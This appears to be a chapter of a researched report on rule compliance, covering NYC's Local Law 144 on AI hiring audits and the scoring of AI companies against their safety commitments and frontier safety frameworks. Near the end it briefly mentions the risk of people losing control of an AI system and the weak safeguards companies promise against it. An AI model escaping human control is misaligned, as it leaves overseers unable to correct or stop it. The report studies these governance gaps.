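Low compliance could also be a cause of strict laws, as well as a result of them. Pritchett argues in a web essay, *Deals versus Rules*, that well-connected firms may want strict rules because they can avoid the cost of complying while their competitors can't. People who care about clean air or safe buildings also want strict rules, but because they want them followed. A weak state could therefore end up with demanding laws because powerful firms expect to escape them.

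Kar and colleagues suggest that a country such as Sudan, where rules are strict but enforcement is very weak, might protect the public better with much simpler rules. Its officials could perhaps enforce a short list of safety requirements, and firms would have less reason to pay to get around them. For capable states, their advice depends on how strict the rules already are. In Uruguay, where the rules are strict and firms mostly comply, they think there may be a good case for easing the rules if that brought more investment. They are more cautious about Poland, where the rules are already less strict and easing them further could mean losing real protection.

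### When copying works

Krause (2013), in *Of institutions and butterflies*, argues that Pritchett and colleagues are too critical of imitation. In biology, mimicry helps the mimic: an edible butterfly can escape being eaten because it looks like a less edible one. Governments also copy each other all the time, often successfully. In the late 19th century, Japan modelled its postal system on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's. More recently, Chile adopted foreign ideas about managing government performance, and Mexico then learned from Chile.

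Krause sees copying as only the start of a successful reform. Reformers then have to overcome resistance in the ministries, staff the offices outside the capital and change whatever doesn't fit. Governments seldom know exactly why an institution works abroad, so they can reasonably start with one that seems to work and adjust it. A copied institution can start working later if the government is able to adapt it.

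Krause also defends governments that copy insincerely. If a donor offers debt relief or cheap loans in return for a strategy document, writing the document is easier than raising taxes. A government that writes one is looking after its own survival. This may be a problem for the donor, but Krause doubts that it always harms the country. He does not consider what else officials might have done with the time they spent on the document, which could matter in a country with few trained officials.

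Krause agrees with Pritchett and colleagues about the weakest states. Where a government can't act as a single body, foreign advisers may plan, write and carry out its reforms, which he calls "institutional ventriloquism". He took part in a study of eight countries recovering from conflict. Seven tried to start budgeting several years ahead, often while officials still couldn't produce a reliable budget for one year, and only one of the seven succeeded.

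Krause picked Japan, Chile and Mexico as successes that support his point, so they show that copying can work but not how often it does. Their governments were also able to learn, which states in a capability trap are not. Still, his examples are another reason not to treat copying itself as evidence of a sham. Pritchett and colleagues partly agree, since they do not object to copying a vaccine or another technical solution that works everywhere. They object to copying in areas such as justice and education, where results depend on officials' judgement in many separate cases.

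### Starting from a problem

Pritchett and colleagues discuss paying for results as a way to stop rewarding form. Birdsall and Savedoff propose "cash on delivery" aid, in which a donor and a government agree on a target, the government chooses how to reach it, and the donor pays once a third party has confirmed the result. A government would gain nothing from an empty courthouse if the money depended on settled cases. But if the target is poorly chosen, officials will neglect whatever it leaves out, as the charity's Asian office did when it counted beneficiaries. Courts, for example, could settle cases faster by deciding them carelessly.

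Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock propose a different way to design reforms, called problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA). Andrews describes three parts. Reformers start with a problem that people in the country recognise, because officials are more willing to change when they must deal with a problem. They then try out small changes, keep what works and build political support before the next step. They also involve many people with different roles, including those who will have to use the new rules, instead of relying on one powerful minister.

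In Mozambique, for example, reformers might have begun by asking why clinics didn't receive the money allocated to them in the budget. They might have tried a simpler payment form in one district, found that it failed because nobody there could authorise payments, and fixed that next. The resulting system might end up close to international best practice or nothing like it.

Much of the evidence for PDIA is historical. Andrews developed it by studying reforms that had made governments work better, and he argues that most budget systems that work well today emerged through this kind of process. Because this method starts from successes, it can't show whether failed reforms also began with a local problem, moved in small steps and involved many people. To find out, a researcher would have to study failures as well, or follow a group of PDIA projects from the start alongside similar conventional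 projects.

Sweden, one of Andrews's main examples, also shows how hard it is to separate PDIA from copying. After a financial crisis in 1992, Swedish reformers drew attention to the failings of the country's public finances and looked for solutions, which fits PDIA well. But they also had a foreign model to copy. Krause notes that they consulted a new index of budget institutions in Europe and did not want Sweden to stay in the "spaghetti league" with Italy. Sweden also had a capable civil service, so its success is weak evidence that the same approach would work in Afghanistan.

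PDIA would also be awkward for donors, because an agency that lends money usually wants to know in advance what the government will adopt and by when, and nobody can know that when a reform proceeds by experiment. A government could also describe a stalled reform as one more experiment. Andrews wants reformers to decide when they will evaluate each step, which would help if they also agreed on how to measure the problem before they began. In the clinic example, they could count the weeks between a clinic's request for money and the day the money arrives.

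## Checks on whether AI laws are obeyed

Few AI laws have been in force long enough for anyone to check whether people obey them. The best-studied exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Researchers have searched employers' websites for the documents the law requires, and the New York State Comptroller has audited the city's enforcement.

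### What Local Law 144 requires

The city passed the law in late 2021 and assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly deals with matters such as deceptive sales practices and unpaid wages. The department wrote the detailed rules, postponed enforcement twice, and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026):

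- An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates in the city that a tool will assess them, and which qualifications and characteristics it looks at.

The notice must also tell candidates that they can ask for a different selection process. But the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant.

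The audit compares how the tool treats people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* defines this as the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For example, if a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 45/60 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination.

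Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The law relies on publicity instead: applicants can avoid employers whose tools look biased, which gives employers a reason to buy fairer tools. If applicants don't read the audits, every employer could comply without reducing discrimination.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. *Null Compliance*, a study of the law by Wright and colleagues, points out that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement, so an employer can't easily work out how much it could be fined. Applicants have no right to sue under the law.

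### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

The law applies if an employer gives 40% of the weight to a program's score, 30% to an interview and 30% to a work sample, because the score outweighs each of the other factors. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the law stops applying, although the program is the same and would probably still help reject most of the same people. Many employers don't use explicit weights, so whether the law covers them depends on how their managers describe their own judgement.

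The law firm Fisher Phillips calls this a loophole. Employers can correctly say that the law doesn't cover them if they make sure that human managers play the main part in a decision. An applicant could therefore be assessed by the same software at two companies but have the law's protection at only one.

The law also doesn't cover software that searches for people who haven't yet applied for a job. It places duties on employers, not on the companies that build and sell the tools, and many of those companies are outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer may therefore be held responsible for software without ever having seen how it works.

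### What 391 websites show

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues posed as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The compliance rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 that posted audits are about 5% of the 391, but the compliance rate would be 90% if the law covered only 20 employers and 9% if it covered 200. Both rates assume that the law covered all 18, although a cautious employer might post an audit that it doesn't have to.

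This is the problem of null compliance. Surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, which makes a figure as low as 20 less likely. But "AI in recruitment" also includes programs that schedule interviews, which the law doesn't cover, and *Null Compliance* found no reliable estimate of how many employers use the kinds of tools the law does cover.

Delay could explain some of the missing documents, because employers had to find auditors in a new industry, but it is a weak explanation when they had more than a year to meet a yearly duty. An early search by Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies' results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. By November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. The searches used different methods, so better searching may explain part of the rise. Only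 about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had a public audit.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. An employer that drops its software has no audit to post, so in a search of websites it looks the same as one that illegally uses the software without posting one. The law may therefore have changed behaviour in a way that lowers the number of published audits.

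Publishing an audit with a poor ratio could also help someone bring a federal discrimination case, which can cost an employer far more than the city's fines. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, this risk would raise the cost of complying well above the auditor's fee. The increase would be largest for employers with the worst results, so they would have the most reason not to publish.

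Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues examined reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may not have published them, the tools may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers may have kept software outside the law's scope when they expected it to do badly. The published audits don't show which of these explanations apply.

### What a bias audit can miss

The law requires independent auditors, who must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the department keeps no list of approved auditors, and each employer chooses and pays its own, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. Nobody has repeated a sample of New York's audits to check whether they were lenient.

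Even a strict auditor may have little information to examine. The vendor usually holds the training data and controls the tool's inner workings, and the employer and its auditor normally have no direct access to either. Many employers also lack complete information on applicants' sex and race. According to the law firm Littler, the department's guidance lets employers rely on the auditor's advice about whether to use artificial test data instead. Such data may show how the tool treats invented applicants, but not what happened to real ones.

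The same guidance allows one audit to cover several kinds of job, which can hide bias completely. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and the tool passes 60 men and 30 women. Another 100 men and 100 women apply for office jobs, and the tool passes 30 men and 60 women. In each job, one sex passes half as often as the other, a ratio of 0.5. If the auditor combines the jobs, 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women pass, so the ratio is 1.

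An employer that published this result would have followed the rule and told applicants nothing useful.

### Why so few people complained

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025, its commissioner told the city council that it had received few. There are good reasons to doubt that this meant employers were obeying the law.

To complain about a missing notice, an applicant has to know that the employer used a tool, which is what the notice would have disclosed. Even applicants who know this usually can't tell how much weight the employer gave the score, so they can't tell whether the law applied. By comparison, workers can complain about unpaid wages because they know what they were paid.

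People who tried to complain could also fail to reach the right office. For a December 2025 audit of the law's first two years, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's records did not list most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so the department couldn't have learned from those records that it was missing them.

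Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller concluded the department could look for violations without a complaint, though it rarely did. The Comptroller seems right, at least about public documents, because the department had already reviewed some companies' published audits.

### A second look at 32 companies

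That review of 32 companies found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audit or its data, the auditor's independence, and how the employer had posted the results.

The 17 possible violations don't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company may account for several and no one has formally decided that they were violations. The comparison is much stronger evidence about the department than about employers, since both sets of reviewers looked at the same companies and reached very different results.

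All 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had posted audits, so they are probably among the more compliant employers in the city. If there were many possible violations even in this group, published audits are not reliable evidence of full compliance. The review did not cover employers that posted no audit, where the most serious violations are likely to be.

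Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But DLA Piper, which advises employers, gives the same figures for the 32 companies, and the department did not reject most of the audit's advice.

### Lack of capacity or lack of will

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the council that the law had been hard to implement because the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, and because the administration of Bill de Blasio, the mayor when the law passed, had provided no new resources for the work. She also said the department took an "education-first approach", which describes a choice about how to enforce the law more than a shortage of money.

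There is good evidence that the city's consumer agency lacked the capacity to enforce the law. The city gave it this technical law in the last month of Mayor de Blasio's term and left it to find the staff. That also counts against the politicians who took credit for the law, because they created a duty without paying anyone to check that it was met. But enforcement began eighteen months after de Blasio left office, so his successor also had time to fund it.

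Limited capacity doesn't fully explain the department's lapses. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had agreed to help with technical questions, but the department did not consult it when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The department also did not follow the "Enforcement Workbook", its own written procedure for such reviews. It didn't routinely track when each company's yearly audit was due, although doing so requires no knowledge of AI.

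Asking another office for help still takes staff time, and an agency with many laws to enforce has to put some of them last. Giving a law low priority doesn't show that anyone wanted it to fail, but it affects an employer's decision about whether to comply in much the same way as a lack of inspectors.

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources as its reason for relying mainly on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, staff training, technical help from the city's technology office and stricter reviews of audits.

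The department agreed to handle complaints better, but it declined to research why they were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the possible violations that the Comptroller had found, although it might review some of them. Its statement that it saw no evidence of widespread violations is weak because it had hardly looked for any.

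### What has happened since

New York got a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, in 2026. Levine told the council in May that the department would have a budget of about $78.5 million and permission to employ 561 people, more than ever before, although it then had only 409 (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). In September he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026).

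If a lack of staff and expertise was the main obstacle to enforcing Local Law 144, enforcement should now start to improve. But funding and leadership changed at almost the same time, so an improvement would not show whether money or leadership had been lacking.

Public accounts of the department's work have so far shown little sign that it is enforcing Local Law 144. Levine's testimony listed more than a dozen companies that the department had acted against, but described none of the cases as involving hiring software. He said that the staff positions due in the 2027 financial year would be used to implement major new laws. In November, WilmerHale gave Local Law 144 as an example of the algorithm rules the department enforces, but cited no case under it. Investigations often stay private until they end, and the analytics division was only two months old, so it is too early to call this a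 failure.

The department has shown that it can act against a large technology company. In September 2026 it announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, a delivery company, over workers' pay. The settlement requires DoorDash to set up a system for workers to send the department information about their trips. Investigators have no comparable source of information under Local Law 144, because an applicant has no record of what the software did.

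The definition also looks likely to stay as it is for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes plans to revise the rules for sightseeing guides, horse-drawn cabs and funeral prices, but not those for hiring tools. But the department can propose rules that aren't on the agenda, as it did in October with one on customer service chatbots.

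Two other measures may eventually help. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes a bill, the POWER Act, that would let individuals and non-profit groups sue over a wide range of unlawful business practices. If it passed and covered Local Law 144, applicants would no longer depend on the department to act. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, which could supply some of the missing figures on how many employers use these tools.

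The problems in New York have different causes, and the city has done most about those that are easiest to fix.

| Problem | Main cause | City's response by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers can place their own tools outside the law | Definition | No planned change to the rules |
| One audit can combine jobs and hide bias | Definition | No planned change to the rules |
| Nobody knows which silent employers the law covers | Definition and detection | Declined to create a process for finding violations without complaints; ordered a study of the tools' effects |
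| Complaints go to the wrong office | Detection | Promised clearer instructions, training and records |
| Reviews miss possible violations | Capacity, and partly will | Promised stricter reviews with technical help; hired analysts |
| The department rarely looks for violations itself | Will, and partly capacity | Declined in its reply to the audit; new leadership since |

### How later state laws differ

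Illinois and Connecticut have since passed their own rules on AI in employment, and neither copied New York's audit requirement. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. An employer there can't satisfy the law by publishing a bad audit result. But someone still has to discover the discrimination, and without mandatory audits they may have less data to work with.

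Illinois employers must also notify employees when they use AI for these decisions, but for several months they had to do so without final rules on what the notice should contain and when to give it. The state postponed a hearing on the draft rules in June 2026. A survey of notices during those months would not have distinguished employers who ignored the law from those who were waiting for the details.

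Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. In the earlier example, the score would probably count, even though it and the interview each had 35% of the weight. This makes it harder for an employer to avoid the law by adjusting the weights, but employers will still be the first to judge what is substantial. The law requires notice but not a bias audit, so employers who admit that it covers them have less to do.

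### Rules for governments' own use of AI

Governments also write rules for their own use of AI. Null compliance should be less of a problem here, since a government knows which agencies its rules bind. Outsiders have still found it hard to find out what those agencies did.

In 2023, Lawrence, Cui and Ho published a review of 45 AI requirements that applied to the US federal government. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could use public records to verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of these, or at most 17. Agencies may have carried out others without publishing anything, so the rest were not necessarily ignored. But the result is still more worrying than a New York employer publishing nothing, because these requirements clearly applied to the government.

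The review describes rules that have since changed. Since December 2020, agencies have had to keep inventories of how they use AI. A 2024 memorandum added that agencies should notify people affected by AI, let them opt out, and provide human review and a way to appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight but dropped the notice and the opt-out.

The 2023 figure is therefore a poor guide to compliance today, and a newer figure could mislead too. An agency that had met every requirement except those on notice and opting out would have gone from partial to full compliance in April 2025 without doing anything, and the people affected by its decisions would be no better informed. Still, openly withdrawing a requirement is different from keeping it in force and ignoring it, because critics can see what the government no longer promises.

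Inventories have survived each change of policy, perhaps because agencies can produce them more easily than a working appeals process. They can also be unreliable if nobody checks them. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported on another audit by the State Comptroller, this time of AI in New York City's own agencies. The Comptroller noted that the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used. The city replied that its latest yearly report listed a record number of tools. That could reflect better reporting or more use of AI, and the list alone can't show how many tools are missing.

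Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar preference for record-keeping in North Carolina, based on interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and 49 policy documents from 19 states. Duties that help the state keep track of its own AI systems were already in effect, while protections for challenging or correcting an AI decision were still only advisory. The state also directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing this instruction expressly creates no enforceable right, so someone who never gets a notice can't use it to demand one.

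They call the danger "legitimacy before protection", meaning that inventories and published plans may win public trust before people affected by a decision can use them to challenge it. They present this as a risk to test and have not shown that it is happening. North Carolina may be doing the easier work first. Its July 2026 plan gives each recommendation a deadline and a responsible official or body. The missing protections are due in 2026 and 2027, and a missed deadline would be evidence against that explanation.

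## AI companies scored against their own safety commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on the models' capabilities. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises, so outsiders have to rely mostly on what the companies publish.

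### Thirty indicators for eight promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company gets a point for an indicator if its own published documents, not leaks or press reports, show that it did what it promised. It gets no point if the documents are unconvincing or the researchers find none.

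One indicator concerns employees who might steal a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI's score on this indicator came about as follows:

1. The companies had promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program".
2. Wang and colleagues turned this into a test. The company must have such a programme, and it must cover the company's models or AI services.
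3. They read OpenAI's documents and used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for more.
4. Two of them scored the indicator separately. Where two scores differed, all four researchers discussed the case and agreed on one.

OpenAI got no point because the scorers found no evidence of an insider-risk programme. The entry cites an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", so the company was apparently addressing the problem. But hiring an investigator is not the same as having a working programme, and a press report would not have counted as evidence anyway. Anthropic got the point because its published security standard mentions such a programme.

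OpenAI met the other two indicators on protecting weights, so it scored 67% on that commitment. Overall, it met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, the highest score. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, had the lowest score, 13%. The mean was 52% in the summary that Wang and colleagues published with the paper, but 53% in one place and 54% in another in the paper itself.

| Commitment | Average score |
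|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help to solve major problems such as climate change | 35% |
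| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Keep model weights secure | 17% |

Small differences between companies mean little because the scores depended a good deal on interpretation. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. They would have agreed on about half by tossing coins.

Eight of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, but each still got all four points for marking such content. Without those 32 points and the indicators they belong to, the overall average would fall from 52% to about 49%.

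### Whether silence means a broken promise

The study's most striking result is the 17% average for securing model weights. With three indicators and 16 companies, 48 points were available, and only eight were awarded. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two each, Amazon and Google got one each, and the other 11 companies got none. In the paper's detailed scores, Palantir also gets all three points because it doesn't develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23% and reduces the number of companies with no points to ten.

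The scores measure companies' disclosures rather than their conduct. For example, companies promised to secure their model weights but not to publish how they do it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, requires publication, so a company could keep the other seven without leaving any public evidence. This resembles the null compliance of New York's employers, but there is less doubt about whom the promises bind, because all of these companies had signed.

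The objection is especially strong for security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without harm. This is a good answer to the claim that companies can't say anything, since a company can mention that it has an insider-threat programme without describing how it works. But the 11 companies that disclosed nothing may still have protected their weights. Weights are expensive to produce, so most companies have a commercial reason to guard them whatever they promised. Some of the 11, such as Meta and Stability AI, also let anyone download the weights of many of their models, and the commitment covers only unreleased weights. The 17% is therefore weak evidence about how well companies protect their models.

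The objection is much weaker for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Rewards can't attract reports if nobody has heard of them, so if researchers find no public programme, there probably isn't a useful one. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this promise. But the average of 34% is too harsh. The companies promised either to set up rewards for their AI systems or to add those systems to an existing rewards programme, and the rubric scores these as two separate indicators. Five companies did one of the two and scored 50%, although they seem to have kept the promise as written. If either is enough, half of the companies kept it.

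The objection doesn't apply to public reporting, because disclosure is what the companies promised. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard. Companies have a commercial reason to describe their products' abilities even if they haven't promised to. The standard was fairly demanding, though, because the tests had to cover severe dangers, such as those involving weapons or child safety. Nvidia published safety results but got no point because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The commitment also covers only tests that a company carried out, so a company that never tested for these dangers had nothing to report.

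The vagueness of a promise does not explain its rank well. The promise to research risks to society is one of the vaguest, but companies averaged 55% on it because the scorers gave credit for any reasonable step. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies scored lowest on the promise to secure model weights, which is fairly specific.

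The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself helped companies meet two indicators on sharing information, which explains at most 7 percentage points of the difference. The rest could be because members take safety more seriously, or because they are prominent companies that publish more about everything.

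Companies' own accounts of their progress are a poor substitute for scoring. Meta said it had fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the promise was to share information beyond what is public. Salesforce took credit for a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each part of it and which of those actions they would not have taken without the commitment.

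### What safety frameworks promise

Sixteen companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and later signers brought the total to 20. Each company was to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can grade these frameworks without access to the companies because the documents are public.

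Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four groups of equal weight:

- Risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
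- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which test results would mean that a model is too dangerous.
- Risk treatment: which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

Scores for each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than an option ("we may consider").

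Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, at 24%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

Stelling and colleagues point out that low scores may be natural, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. They therefore also compared the companies with each other, by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these into a "peer ceiling". Suppose one company scores 80% for audits and 0% for emergency drills, while another scores 0% and 80%. Each averages 40%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 80%.

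| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by adopting commitments that its competitors have already published. The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, since taking the best of 12 scores on every criterion also favors cases where the graders were generous. Some of the best commitments may also have been easy to make, because a company whose models are nowhere near a danger threshold gives up little by promising a lot. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

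The gap between the median score and the ceiling is widest for governance, and lack of capacity is a poor explanation for it. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and large AI companies can afford them. Yet eight of the 12 frameworks scored 0% for a senior risk officer, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. Lack of knowledge is a better explanation for the low ceiling in risk analysis, because perhaps nobody yet knows how to calculate the risk from a new AI model. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to keep people from losing control of an AI system either. The median score for safeguards against that danger was 6%, and the frameworks mostly described research that companies hoped to do.

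### From "will" to "may"

Outsiders can hold a company to its framework only if they can tell when the company has broken it. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. OpenAI's framework let its leaders accept whatever risk remained after safeguards. Meta's danger threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so it might never apply if a competitor's model could do the same.

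Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft with a final version in August, and Google DeepMind went from version 2.0 to 3.0.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | No commitment to outside tests of safeguards |
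| Google DeepMind | A threshold for models that speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace | Speeding it up substantially "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | The case that a model is safe "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

These changes all make it harder to prove that a company has broken its commitments. They don't show that its work became less careful, since a company can improve its practice while simplifying its documents. A lawyer might also advise a company to write "may" instead of "will" now that some state laws make frameworks binding. But neither company published clear reasons for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were applying what they had learned or lowering their standards.

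The SaferAI scores measure what companies promise in their documents, not whether they keep those promises. xAI was one of four companies with the top score, 75%, for promising to tell the public about risks. In July 2025 it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's safety tests.

### Grades for conduct in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to cover what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The indicators include safety tests, results on public benchmarks, treatment of whistleblowers and military work. The experts could weight them as they saw fit.

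| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Meta scored one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's criteria but came well behind it in the index. Stelling and colleagues noticed a similar difference with an earlier edition. They attribute it to Meta's more explicit written commitments, while the index also covers research and model cards, among other things. At least as these graders judge it, the quality of a company's framework is therefore an unreliable guide to the rest of its safety work.

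Meta's overall grade rose from the previous edition, in winter 2025, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert, so some of the grade changes may come from the changes in method.

The graders are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add the safeguards each use needs. That may explain part of Mistral's grade, but it doesn't justify failing to publish a framework.

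Three years after companies promised to secure their model weights, outsiders still couldn't tell whether they had done so. The index, like the White House scores, could not establish this. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it, and it had to assume that official reports were true.

### Late frameworks and a missing report

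The Seoul commitments had a deadline, so the companies that missed it are easier to identify. Stelling and colleagues list six that signed but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed, but they are neither on this list nor among the 12 companies whose frameworks the researchers graded. Between 12 and 14 of the 20 signatories had therefore published a framework.

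The simplest explanation for the companies that still had not published a full framework in 2026 is that signing brought some credit and failing to publish had few consequences. Delay is a weak explanation, because in July 2026 the index was still recommending that Mistral and Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu) publish a full framework, more than two years after they signed. Lack of capacity is not convincing either, because a few people can write a framework in a few months, and Magic, a much smaller company than most of the signatories, wrote one. It is hard to be sure of the reason, since a company may also have lost interest in building the most advanced models and so have less to write about.

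xAI is a case of partial compliance. It had a draft by February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and a final version in August. In between, it released Grok 4. The draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published the following month, left the thresholds out.

xAI could argue that a draft did not bind it, and that it removed the thresholds because they were badly designed. But the order of events is hard to reconcile with a framework that guided the company's decisions. If the thresholds were wrong, xAI could have explained this when it released the model. Instead, outsiders got neither the promised test results nor a reason for the change. The experts behind the 2026 index still found no procedure at xAI that linked a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

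### Safeguards that companies added

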